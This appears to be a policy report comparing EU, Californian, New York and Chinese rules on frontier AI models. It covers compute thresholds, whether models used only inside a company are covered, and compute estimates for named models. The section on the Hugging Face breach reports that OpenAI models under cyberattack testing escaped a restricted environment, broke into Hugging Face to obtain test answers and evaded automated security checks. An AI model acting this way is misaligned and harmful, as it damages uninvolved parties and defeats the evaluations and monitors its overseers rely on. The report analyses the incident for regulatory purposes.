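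California and New York have no such means either, and they require less. Developers don't have to state training compute in their release reports. A developer that estimates its model's training compute at 9.8 × 10^25 operations can conclude that it has no duties without showing anyone the calculation. New York's office could change this for large frontier developers because it decides what their disclosure statements must contain, but a company that believes it is below the threshold wouldn't file one.

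An inspector could partly check training compute using a cloud company's billing records. These show how many chips a customer rented and for how long (N and L in the hardware formula), and manufacturers publish the peak speed (H). From these figures, the inspector could calculate the most compute a run could have used. For example, two million H100-hours can provide at most about 7 × 10^24 FLOP at the peak speed the Commission uses. Ansari rates such records as usable today, but they don't cover chips that a developer owns, and each cloud company has records only of its own share of a run.

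Counting operations on the chip itself would be more direct. H100s already contain counters that track floating-point operations, but these were designed for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against a developer determined to cheat. Tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, according to an estimate he cites, and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful.

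Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report that lists each training activity, its compute and the reason for every exclusion, in enough detail for an auditor to check. Regulators could require this much sooner. The EU already requires providers to document their assumptions, but a provider that calculates that its model is below the threshold sends no notification, so the Commission would have to ask for the calculation.

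## Are models covered before release or when used only inside the company?

The EU's duties generally begin when a provider places a model on the market. California and New York treat a company as a frontier developer from the day it starts training a frontier model, and large frontier developers there must also deal with the risks of models that only their own staff use. China's Interim Measures don't apply to a model that is never used to serve the public. These differences began to matter in practice in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model took part in a break-in at another company.

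| Stage | EU | California and New York | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a large training run | The provider may have to notify the Commission | No duty | No duty |
| Training | The provider must manage systemic risk if it goes on to release the model | The company becomes a frontier developer | No duty |
| Internal testing | Generally exempt | The developer must report critical safety incidents | No duty |
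| Everyday internal use | Duties apply in some cases, and lawyers disagree about others | Large developers must assess catastrophic risk and send the state summaries | No duty |
| Release | All duties apply | The developer must publish a release report | Basic duties, plus an assessment and filing for services that meet the public-opinion test |

### Placing a model on the EU market

A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Payment is not necessary, so a free chatbot counts. The European Commission's guidelines also list API or cloud access, a public download, a copy on a customer's own servers, and a mobile app built on the model as examples. The provider's location makes no difference, so a Californian laboratory that first opens its API to customers in Lisbon on 3 March places its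 model on the market that day.

A developer can also become a provider through another company's product. Suppose it supplies a model to a Canadian company, which uses it to build an app and launches the app in the EU. The Commission treats the developer as the model's provider unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU, in which case the Canadian company becomes the provider. The law firm Weil advises American developers that want to stay outside the Act to put this exclusion in their contracts.

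### Duties that reach back before release

Some of the EU AI Act's duties seem to start before a model is placed on the market. Providers must manage systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including training, and may have to notify the Commission before training begins. But under recital 97, the obligations apply once the model is on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Article 2(8) separately excludes pre-market research, testing and development.

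These provisions fit together reasonably well for a model that the company later sells, because the company can't show at release that it managed the risks of training unless it did so during training. The EU's voluntary code of practice is more explicit. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that companies that sign the code promise to continue developing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable.

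The EU rules fit poorly when a company never releases its model. Suppose a company notifies the Commission in January that it will train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, finishes in June, and decides in September to keep the model for its own researchers. The Commission knows that the model exists, but it may have no clear power to demand safety work on it. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, which is easier to reconcile with the Act when the company plans a release.

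An internal model can also be covered because it was developed from a model already on sale. If a company sells a model and then trains it further into a much stronger version for its staff, the duties for the first version should extend to the second, since the Commission counts both as one model. An equally strong internal model from a fresh pre-training run would not be covered on this basis.

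### When internal use counts

Recital 97 exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for "purely internal processes", if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Section 3.1.2 of the guidelines therefore treats a model as placed on the market if its internal use fails either condition.

If a laboratory uses an unreleased model to check every answer from its public chatbot before the user sees it, the model is probably essential to the service. Using the model to rank job applicants for its Dublin office affects their rights. A model used to summarise staff meeting minutes would normally not be essential to the service or affect anyone's rights.

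It is much harder to classify an unreleased model that writes most of the code for the company's next product, or one that generates the training data for a smaller model on sale. The recital refers to *providing* a product, which suggests that the product must depend on the internal model while customers are using it. On a broader reading, a model is also essential if the company could not have built the product without it. The narrower reading seems more natural, but it would exempt AI research and development, which is probably the most important internal use.

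Pistillo argues for wider coverage based on the Act's rules for AI systems, which combine models with the software and tools that let them act. A company puts a system "into service" if it supplies the system for its own use in the EU, and recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system that is put into service. If a laboratory gives a coding agent to its engineers in Paris, the Act could therefore cover the underlying model, even if no customer ever uses it. Pistillo adds that excluding such models would be odd, because the Act could then apply to a company's weaker, specialised internal systems but not to its most capable ones.

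The main difficulty for Pistillo's argument is recital 97, under which the exemption for purely internal processes applies "in any case". This seems to override the rule about systems, so his argument may add little unless the internal use is essential to a product or affects people's rights. He accepts that the question is open.

The Act also exempts models developed and put into service for the *sole* purpose of scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. He compares it with the EU's chemicals regulation, which regulates experiments more lightly if they take place under controlled conditions and use less than a tonne of a substance a year. That regulation treats scaling up production as product research. By analogy, a model trained to study how deception arises would be exempt,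 but a model that helps to build a future commercial model would not.

### Internal use under the state laws

California's law requires a large frontier developer's safety framework to cover how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. The developer must also regularly send summaries of any such assessments to the state. The definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing and storing a model, so a company can't disregard a danger merely because the model is unreleased.

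The release report is due later, when the developer makes the model available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly to let them evaluate or help develop the model does not count as deployment, so a developer can have an independent laboratory test an unreleased model without publishing a report on it.

New York's amended act also applies from the training stage and requires the same summaries, but its territorial clause could matter more for internal models than for released ones. A popular public model will almost certainly operate partly in New York, while a model trained in Texas and used only by staff in San Francisco might have no link to the state.

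The revenue test leaves a larger gap in both states. An independent laboratory that is funded by investors and has no revenue could train a model with 10^27 operations and use it to design the next one without a safety framework or an assessment of internal use. It would still have to report critical safety incidents.

The definition of a frontier model may also leave out some models that are still being trained. It covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a snapshot that staff start using after 7 × 10^25 operations does not yet seem to qualify, although its developer already has frontier status. The developer might not have to report an incident involving that snapshot.

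### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data sets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said its models had done it. The company had been testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, when they left a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

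Two models took part in the intrusion. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes as OpenAI's flagship. The other was more capable and was the main driver of the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI later described this second model as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release.

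The two models may differ in status under EU law. If Sol was on the EU market, OpenAI's duties to secure it and report serious incidents should apply even when the incident happens during an internal test, subject to the grace period for older models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that these duties may not cover the prototype, because OpenAI never placed it on the market. OpenAI's statement makes no legal argument, but it describes the model as a research prototype, which is close to the wording of the Act's exclusions.

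Legal scholars are less willing to treat the prototype's status as decisive. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This may be because Sol was involved in this breach, whereas the next incident might involve only unreleased models. Even Pistillo's broad reading excludes testing done before a company starts using a model internally. Whether the prototype was covered could therefore depend largely on whether OpenAI's staff were already using it for ordinary work, and whether any of them did so in the EU.

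The European Commission has acted without publicly settling this question. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reports. Withdrawal would have no effect on a model that was never on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office has also asked both companies for information about their models' break-ins, because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. It adds that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies. The Office can request information about Sol without taking a position on the prototype.

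Bastians and Herbosch note that OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report on a separate incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv observes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

The American state laws don't depend on a model being placed on the market, but they may not have required a report of the breach either. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a critical safety incident by the same four categories. Three of them require physical or catastrophic harm, which the breach did not cause. It would therefore be reportable only under the fourth, which concerns models that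 deceive their developers.

That category leaves out deception in a test designed to provoke it. Arnold and Llerena think this exclusion arguably doesn't apply, because OpenAI was testing cyberattack skills and had not planned an attack on a real company. They were unsure about deception when they wrote in July, but the case for it became stronger in August, when the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. The incident must also show materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because the damage fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in losses. The laws also apply only if at least one of the models was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI's statement gives no compute figure for either model.

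### The case for covering internal models

A company's best model is often available only inside the company. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, and the prototype in the July breach was more capable than anything the public could use at the time. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow as developers use their own models to speed up their research. Developers may also run internal models with fewer safeguards, especially when they want to measure a model's full abilities.

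If duties start only at release, a company can avoid them by keeping a powerful model in-house while getting much of its benefit. Outsiders still bear some of the risk. OpenAI's test harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in it, before any release decision.

Earlier reporting could also have given a regulator some warning. According to The Next Web, an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, and the evaluation continued even after another alert in June. Apparently nobody had been physically harmed by then, so the state laws would probably not have required a report. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring reports of model theft or loss of control even when nobody is hurt, because governments otherwise learn little from reports that they wouldn't already know from the news.

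### The case against

Members of the public can't ask an unreleased model for help with a weapon, so a company may reasonably postpone some safeguards against misuse until release. The case for postponing is much weaker for safeguards against theft of the weights or a model escaping control, because neither risk depends on public access.

Testing is also how developers discover that a model is dangerous. If every internal test brought new paperwork or legal exposure, they might test less. Arnold and Llerena see this risk in laws that require companies to report their assessments but set no minimum standard for them, because a company that assesses less has less to report. They suggest setting minimum requirements and letting companies combine and anonymise their reports.

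Reports on unreleased models also raise confidentiality concerns, because they could reveal trade secrets or dangerous abilities. Some state laws limit how far officials can share what they learn about internal use, but Arnold and Llerena argue that such information is much less useful if it stays in a state agency that can't act on it.

Another objection to covering internal models in the EU is that the EU has a weaker claim to regulate a model used only by staff in California than a product sold in Europe. The unit that would evaluate such models also had 36 people when enforcement began, so a duty to evaluate every internal model fully would probably overwhelm it.

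Most of these objections apply to heavy duties on each model and are weaker against periodic summaries like those California requires. METR has argued that regular reporting also removes the pressure to rush an assessment just before a launch. Checking what companies report is a harder problem, because customers and independent researchers can't examine models they can't access. Protection for employees who report dangers, which California provides and New York does not, is therefore probably more useful for internal models than for released ones.

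## Which released models does each law catch?

The leading American models very probably exceed both the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The best Chinese open-weight models are near or somewhat above the EU threshold and far below the American one. Chinese rules cover the developers of these models because the developers run public chat services. No model in the table below falls under the main duties of all four laws.

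Most of the compute figures are third-party estimates. The main source is Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute with a database of more than 3,700 models. For xAI, Meta and Mistral, the table uses recent large models for which Epoch AI gives a figure, although these companies have newer models.

Three of the Chinese entries are training compute estimates from the formula 6 × P × D, where P is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives both numbers for V4-Pro. The token count for Qwen3, an older Alibaba model, comes from *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives that model's parameter count, and the estimate assumes it was trained on 33 trillion tokens, the same number as V4-Pro.

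| Model (developer) | Training compute in FLOP | Source and confidence | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? | Developer revenue above $500 million? | Public service in mainland China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Undisclosed | Inferred from spending and older models | Almost certainly | Very likely | Yes | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Undisclosed | Inferred from older models | Almost certainly | Very likely | Yes | No |
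| Gemini 4 (Google) | Undisclosed | Inferred from older models | Almost certainly | Very likely | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, approximate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, speculative | Very likely | Uncertain | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, low precision | Very likely | Uncertain | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI, no figure | Very likely | Probably not | Yes | No |
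| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | 5.2 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, high precision but made during training | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, high precision | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Doubao-pro (ByteDance) | 2.5 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, high precision | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, low precision | Probably | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, low precision | Probably | No | Uncertain | No |
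| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | About 2 × 10^25 | Calculated, with an assumed token count | Very likely | Almost certainly not | Uncertain | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 9.7 × 10^24 before post-training | Calculated from *DeepSeek-V4* | Borderline | No | Uncertain | Yes |
| Qwen3, largest version (Alibaba) | 4.8 × 10^24 | Calculated from published counts | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | Undisclosed | Epoch AI, judged from its small size | Probably not | No | Yes | No |

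A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP comes under the EU's stricter duties only if its provider places it on the EU market. The revenue column includes affiliates, so xAI meets the revenue test through its parent company, SpaceX. Revenue is uncertain for Mistral, Moonshot and DeepSeek, but this doesn't change which laws cover the models listed, because the revenue test applies only to developers of models above 10^26 FLOP.

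### How outsiders estimate training compute

When a developer publishes enough detail, Epoch AI uses the same two kinds of calculation as the European Commission. It estimated Llama 3.1 405B's training compute from the number of parameters and training tokens, and GPT-4's from the chips used and the length of the training run. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP contains 33 estimates, of which Epoch labels 9 "high-precision", 14 "low-precision" and 10 "speculative".

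When those details are missing, a reported training cost can help estimate compute. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, which runs from just above the EU threshold to the American one. For the first Mistral Large, Epoch AI combined a known training cost with a cloud company's prices for renting chips.

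Some estimates near the threshold depend on judgement. Inflection AI reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Given Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Epoch AI instead listed the model at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, because Inflection AI had reported that much for the older Inflection-2 and the newer model scored better. But a better model doesn't necessarily use more compute, so Inflection-2.5 may not belong on the list.

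When a developer does not disclose a language model's training compute, Epoch AI often has to estimate it from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute at which each curve matches the model's score and takes the median across benchmarks. Developers learn to get more from the same compute over time, so Epoch AI fits the curves only to relatively efficient models.

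To check the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated each from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put it above the EU threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro has a benchmark-based estimate of 1.6 × 10^25. With an average error, the true figure could be as low as 7 × 10^24 or as high as 3.5 × 10^25. Providers, by comparison, must estimate their own compute to within 30%.

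Estimates in Epoch AI's main database can have larger errors. Epoch AI describes its "confident" records as accurate within a factor of three, "likely" ones within a factor of ten and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. For a speculative estimate of 10^26, the true figure could therefore be as low as 3 × 10^24, below both thresholds.

The benchmark method is least useful for the newest models. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so part of their score comes from compute used at that stage rather than in training. Epoch AI therefore gives no figures for OpenAI's o1 and o3, but it puts them above 10^25 FLOP because OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had enough chips for training on that scale.

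*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's parameter count from how many facts it can recall. For four versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2, each with 1 trillion parameters, its estimates ranged from 682 billion to 1.4 trillion. These estimates are fairly accurate, but a parameter count isn't enough to determine a model's legal status. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, so an estimate of its training compute based on the total would be about 33 times too high. An outsider would also need to know the number of training tokens.

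This leaves only indirect evidence for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The evidence is strongest for Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At the illustrative chip prices used earlier for New York's cost test, a run of 10^26 operations costs between $83 million and $139 million, or about 1% of that quarter's spending. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would also have used less than a quarter of the compute xAI used for Grok-3, released in February 2025.

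It would be surprising if any of the three current leaders had used so little compute, but it is possible, because OpenAI probably used less to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor.

### How many models exceed each threshold?

Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP stops in mid-2025. The models come from 12 developers: seven American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection), three Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu), Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia. Epoch AI thinks another 22 models are below the threshold but can't rule out that they exceed it. Some of the 33 may also be below it, since six of the estimates are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

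Only two models on the list have estimates above the American threshold of 10^26. Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, is fairly clearly above it. Claude Opus 4 is estimated at 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch AI's probable range is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. In September 2026, Epoch AI also named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI's published figures therefore put three models above the threshold, or two without Opus 4. The three current leaders would probably bring the total to at least five.

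Trade reports from spring 2026 give very different counts of the models above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. In April, Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* (2026) attributed a count of 12 "notable" models to Epoch AI. In early May, the same publisher's *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026) reported more than 30. It called this a surge in under two weeks but acknowledged that a change of method might explain part of it.

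There was almost certainly no surge. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* had counted over 30 such models by June 2025, ten months before the report of 12. A model's training compute never falls, so a count using the same definition throughout could not have dropped to 12 and then risen again.

The difference probably comes from the definition of "notable". Epoch AI calls a model notable if it meets criteria such as advancing the state of the art or having more than a million monthly users, and its wider lists include many models that don't. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), only 156 of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP were notable. The definition may not explain the whole gap at 10^25 FLOP, because most models that large are prominent. The April count may also have left out models without a firm compute estimate.

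The May figure looks like the 2025 count presented as new. The same report gives the growth in frontier training compute as 44-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI's estimate is about fivefold. *Data on AI Models* gives 4.4-fold for notable models since 2010, so the trade report may have left out the decimal point.

The number of models above 10^25 must now be well over 33, but Epoch AI's newest publications, up to 3 December 2026, don't include an updated count. In 2024, Epoch AI saw an average of roughly two new models a month above the threshold. If that pace continued after June 2025, developers would have added 34 more by the end of November 2026, bringing the total to the high sixties. This estimate is rough because the pace has probably changed.

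A legal count would differ from Epoch AI's. Like the Commission, Epoch AI mostly counts one model per pre-training run, but it lists o1 and o3 separately from GPT-4o. If OpenAI built all three from the same run, the Commission would count them as one model. Epoch AI's list also includes models that may never have been on the EU market.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons that "large numbers of models" had probably used more compute than the threshold. In December 2024 the Commission had spoken of only a handful of companies. Both statements can be true, since a few developers account for most of the models.

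### The claim that no model reaches 10^26

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. Epoch AI labels the estimate high-precision, and it would have to be more than 4.6 times too high for Grok-3 to fall below the threshold. If the estimate is right, Brookings was wrong when it wrote, after California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, that no current foundation model met the threshold and that it was several orders of magnitude above current training runs.

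The description of the threshold as several orders of magnitude above current runs was also wrong. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had already used about a fifth of the threshold amount. If the description were right, the largest models of 2025 would be about the size of GPT-3, from 2020.

Brookings also estimated that the law covered five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that no model had reached 10^26, because a company could then be covered only if it had started a training run that would. The number is plausible, but the list of names omits xAI, the company with the clearest public evidence of a model above the threshold. Epoch AI's list has no Microsoft model even above 10^25, and its highest estimate for Meta is about half the American threshold. Both companies could since have started larger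 runs, so the law may cover them today.

### What developers have accepted themselves

A developer knows its own training compute, so what it does to comply with the law can be better evidence than an outside estimate. In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework expressly to comply with SB 53, which requires one only from large frontier developers. Anthropic therefore evidently believes that it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The framework doesn't identify that model, but its publication makes it more likely that Claude Fable 5.2, a later flagship, is also above the threshold. A general safety policy is much weaker evidence, because several laboratories published one before any law required it.

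A company can sign the EU's whole code of practice without admitting that it has a systemic-risk model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral had signed the whole code when the Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025. So had several small companies whose models were trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, because most of the code's chapters cover duties that apply to every general-purpose model.

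xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which applies to providers of systemic-risk models and has no use for anyone else. That is close to an acceptance of coverage, and it fits the estimates for Grok-3 and Grok 4. Meta refused to sign the code at all. The refusal doesn't affect its duties under the Act. With an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 based on published details, Llama 3.1 405B is one of the clearest cases above the EU threshold, whatever Meta thinks of the code.

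No Chinese developer was on that first list. For DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, an outsider therefore has to rely on the arithmetic.

### Overlaps between the laws

The current leading American models and Grok 4 very probably fall under the EU, Californian and New York laws. The Chinese rules don't cover them because their developers don't offer them to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company would come under all four laws if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, offered it to the public in mainland China, sold access in Europe and the United States, and had enough revenue.

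None of the Chinese models in the table is close to 10^26 operations. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so its training would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach that level. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3 were trained on 33 trillion and 36 trillion tokens. A shortage of computing power may be part of the reason. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

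Several Chinese models nevertheless reach the EU's stricter class. Kimi K3 would pass 10^25 FLOP with a little over 16 trillion training tokens, about half of what DeepSeek and Alibaba used, so it is very likely above the threshold. Moonshot has published the model's weights, and the Commission counts a public download as placing a model on the EU market. Doubao-pro is also above the threshold, but ByteDance would have EU duties for it only if it supplied the model in the EU.

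The models that only EU law catches are mostly older Western ones, such as GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2. All three were released before August 2025, so the grace period gives their providers until August 2027 to comply. For now, the EU's lower threshold has less practical effect than the number of models between 10^25 and 10^26 suggests, but its effect grows with each new Western model in that range.

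Only the Chinese assessment covers Qwen3 and V4-Flash, the smaller model in *DeepSeek-V4*. V4-Flash activates 13 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the EU threshold. Most of the 1,245 services on China's filing list are probably also covered only by the Chinese assessment.

Small models from leading American laboratories can fall outside all four sets of heavier duties. Epoch AI thinks o4-mini was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP because of its size, and OpenAI doesn't offer it to the Chinese public. OpenAI would still have to meet the EU's ordinary duties for general-purpose models, such as having a copyright policy. Its revenue and larger models make it a large frontier developer in California, but the main duties there don't cover o4-mini.

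### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the EU threshold

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is very close to the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Its pre-training took 6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13), or 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 3% below the threshold. It would have reached the threshold with about a trillion more training tokens.

Post-training may well have pushed V4-Pro over the threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. At that ratio, V4-Pro's total training compute would be 9.8 × 10^24, still below the threshold. But developers have greatly increased post-training since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, and a post-training share of only about 3% would take V4-Pro over the threshold. The attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning presumably count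 toward the total as well. If DeepSeek used V4-Pro itself to generate private training data, about 3 trillion tokens would be enough on their own to cross the threshold.

The formula also omits some of the pre-training computation. It counts the operations that involve the model's parameters, but not those that compare each token with earlier ones, which grow as the text gets longer. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on sequences of up to a million tokens, using techniques that reduce this extra computation but don't eliminate it. A full count would therefore probably put the model slightly above 10^25.

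DeepSeek could still conclude that it had nothing to notify. An honest estimate of 9.8 × 10^24 would be within the Commission's 30% margin even if the true total were 1.1 × 10^25. If DeepSeek did notify, it could contest the classification, and exceeding the threshold so narrowly would help its case. It might also cite evidence that open models lag behind closed ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the best open-weight model on cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

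If V4-Pro is classified as a systemic-risk model in the EU, it loses the exemption for open-weight models and DeepSeek must meet all the Article 55 duties. The classification does not affect coverage elsewhere. V4-Pro was trained with about a tenth of the compute needed for coverage in California and New York, and the Chinese rules apply because DeepSeek offers a public app.

According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the base version of that newer model performs on par with V4-Pro's while activating fewer parameters, at most 16 billion. To reach the EU threshold, it would have needed about 104 trillion training tokens, three times V4-Pro's total. Unless DeepSeek used an extraordinary amount of data or post-training, the model is below the threshold.

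### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the American threshold

GPT-4.5 may be above the American threshold, despite its place in Epoch AI's list. Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimate is 6.4 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold, but if that is an underestimate by the method's average error, the true figure is 1.4 × 10^26. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI put GPT-4.5's pre-training cost at around $200 million. At the same illustrative prices, that would pay for between 1.4 × 10^26 and 2.4 × 10^26 operations.

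GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI chose a smaller model and put more effort into post-training, where extra compute was bringing larger gains. It roughly estimates that new post-training techniques let a developer use about a tenth of the pre-training compute for the same performance. California's definition could therefore include GPT-4.5 and exclude GPT-5, even though GPT-5 outperformed it on many useful tasks, such as coding.

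Neither release required a report under SB 53, because both came before the law took effect in January 2026. GPT-5's training compute could still matter for later versions, since California's count is cumulative. If GPT-5 began at 5 × 10^25 operations, OpenAI could make it a frontier model by using the same amount again on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites a 2025 estimate that developers could scale reinforcement learning tenfold every four months, so a model could cross the threshold through updates alone.

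In the EU, the compliance date for GPT-5 depends on whether it came from a new pre-training run. OpenAI released the model on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off for the grace period, so if the run was new, OpenAI's duties began at once. If OpenAI built GPT-5 on a run behind a model already on the EU market, the Commission would treat the two as one model, and OpenAI would have until August 2027 to comply.

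## How well does training compute pick out dangerous models?

Training compute is a fairly good guide to which models are most capable overall, but a much weaker guide to which are dangerous. Most defenders of compute thresholds accept this and see compute as an easy first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. This is a better response to the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models than to the complaint that they miss dangerous ones.

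### The case for compute

Lennart Heim co-wrote the two papers that make the main case, both titled *Training Compute Thresholds*. Heim and Koessler (2024) gave the early version, and Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) restated it with more reservations in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The main practical advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts, so a law can require strong security for the whole training run. Test results and user numbers come too late for that. Compute is also easy to calculate.

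Reaching the thresholds costs too much to happen by accident. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, and they call this estimate optimistic. The thresholds therefore leave out students, academics and most start-ups, although the amount of computing the same money buys doubles about every two years.

Compute is also hard to game, because a developer that cuts training compute and changes nothing else gets a worse model. By contrast, it might lower its model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less useful.

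The most disputed claim is that models trained with more compute tend to be riskier, and it depends on three relationships. More compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. A model with a lower loss usually performs better on practical tasks. Better performance usually means more risk, because people can misuse the model in more ways and rely on it more heavily.

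The link between compute and loss is the best established, and Erben and colleagues illustrate it with data on 231 language models. The links from loss to capability and from capability to risk are weaker. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and the risk from an ability also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also treats compute as a less direct indicator of risk than capability, and advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute.

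### Compute and general capability

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It separated the effect of compute from those of the release date, the developer and the individual model. Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

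Compute explained 32% of the differences in performance across all the models, and 45% among those from major developers. It mattered far more for the best models, accounting for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the top model at the start of the period, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the top model at the end.

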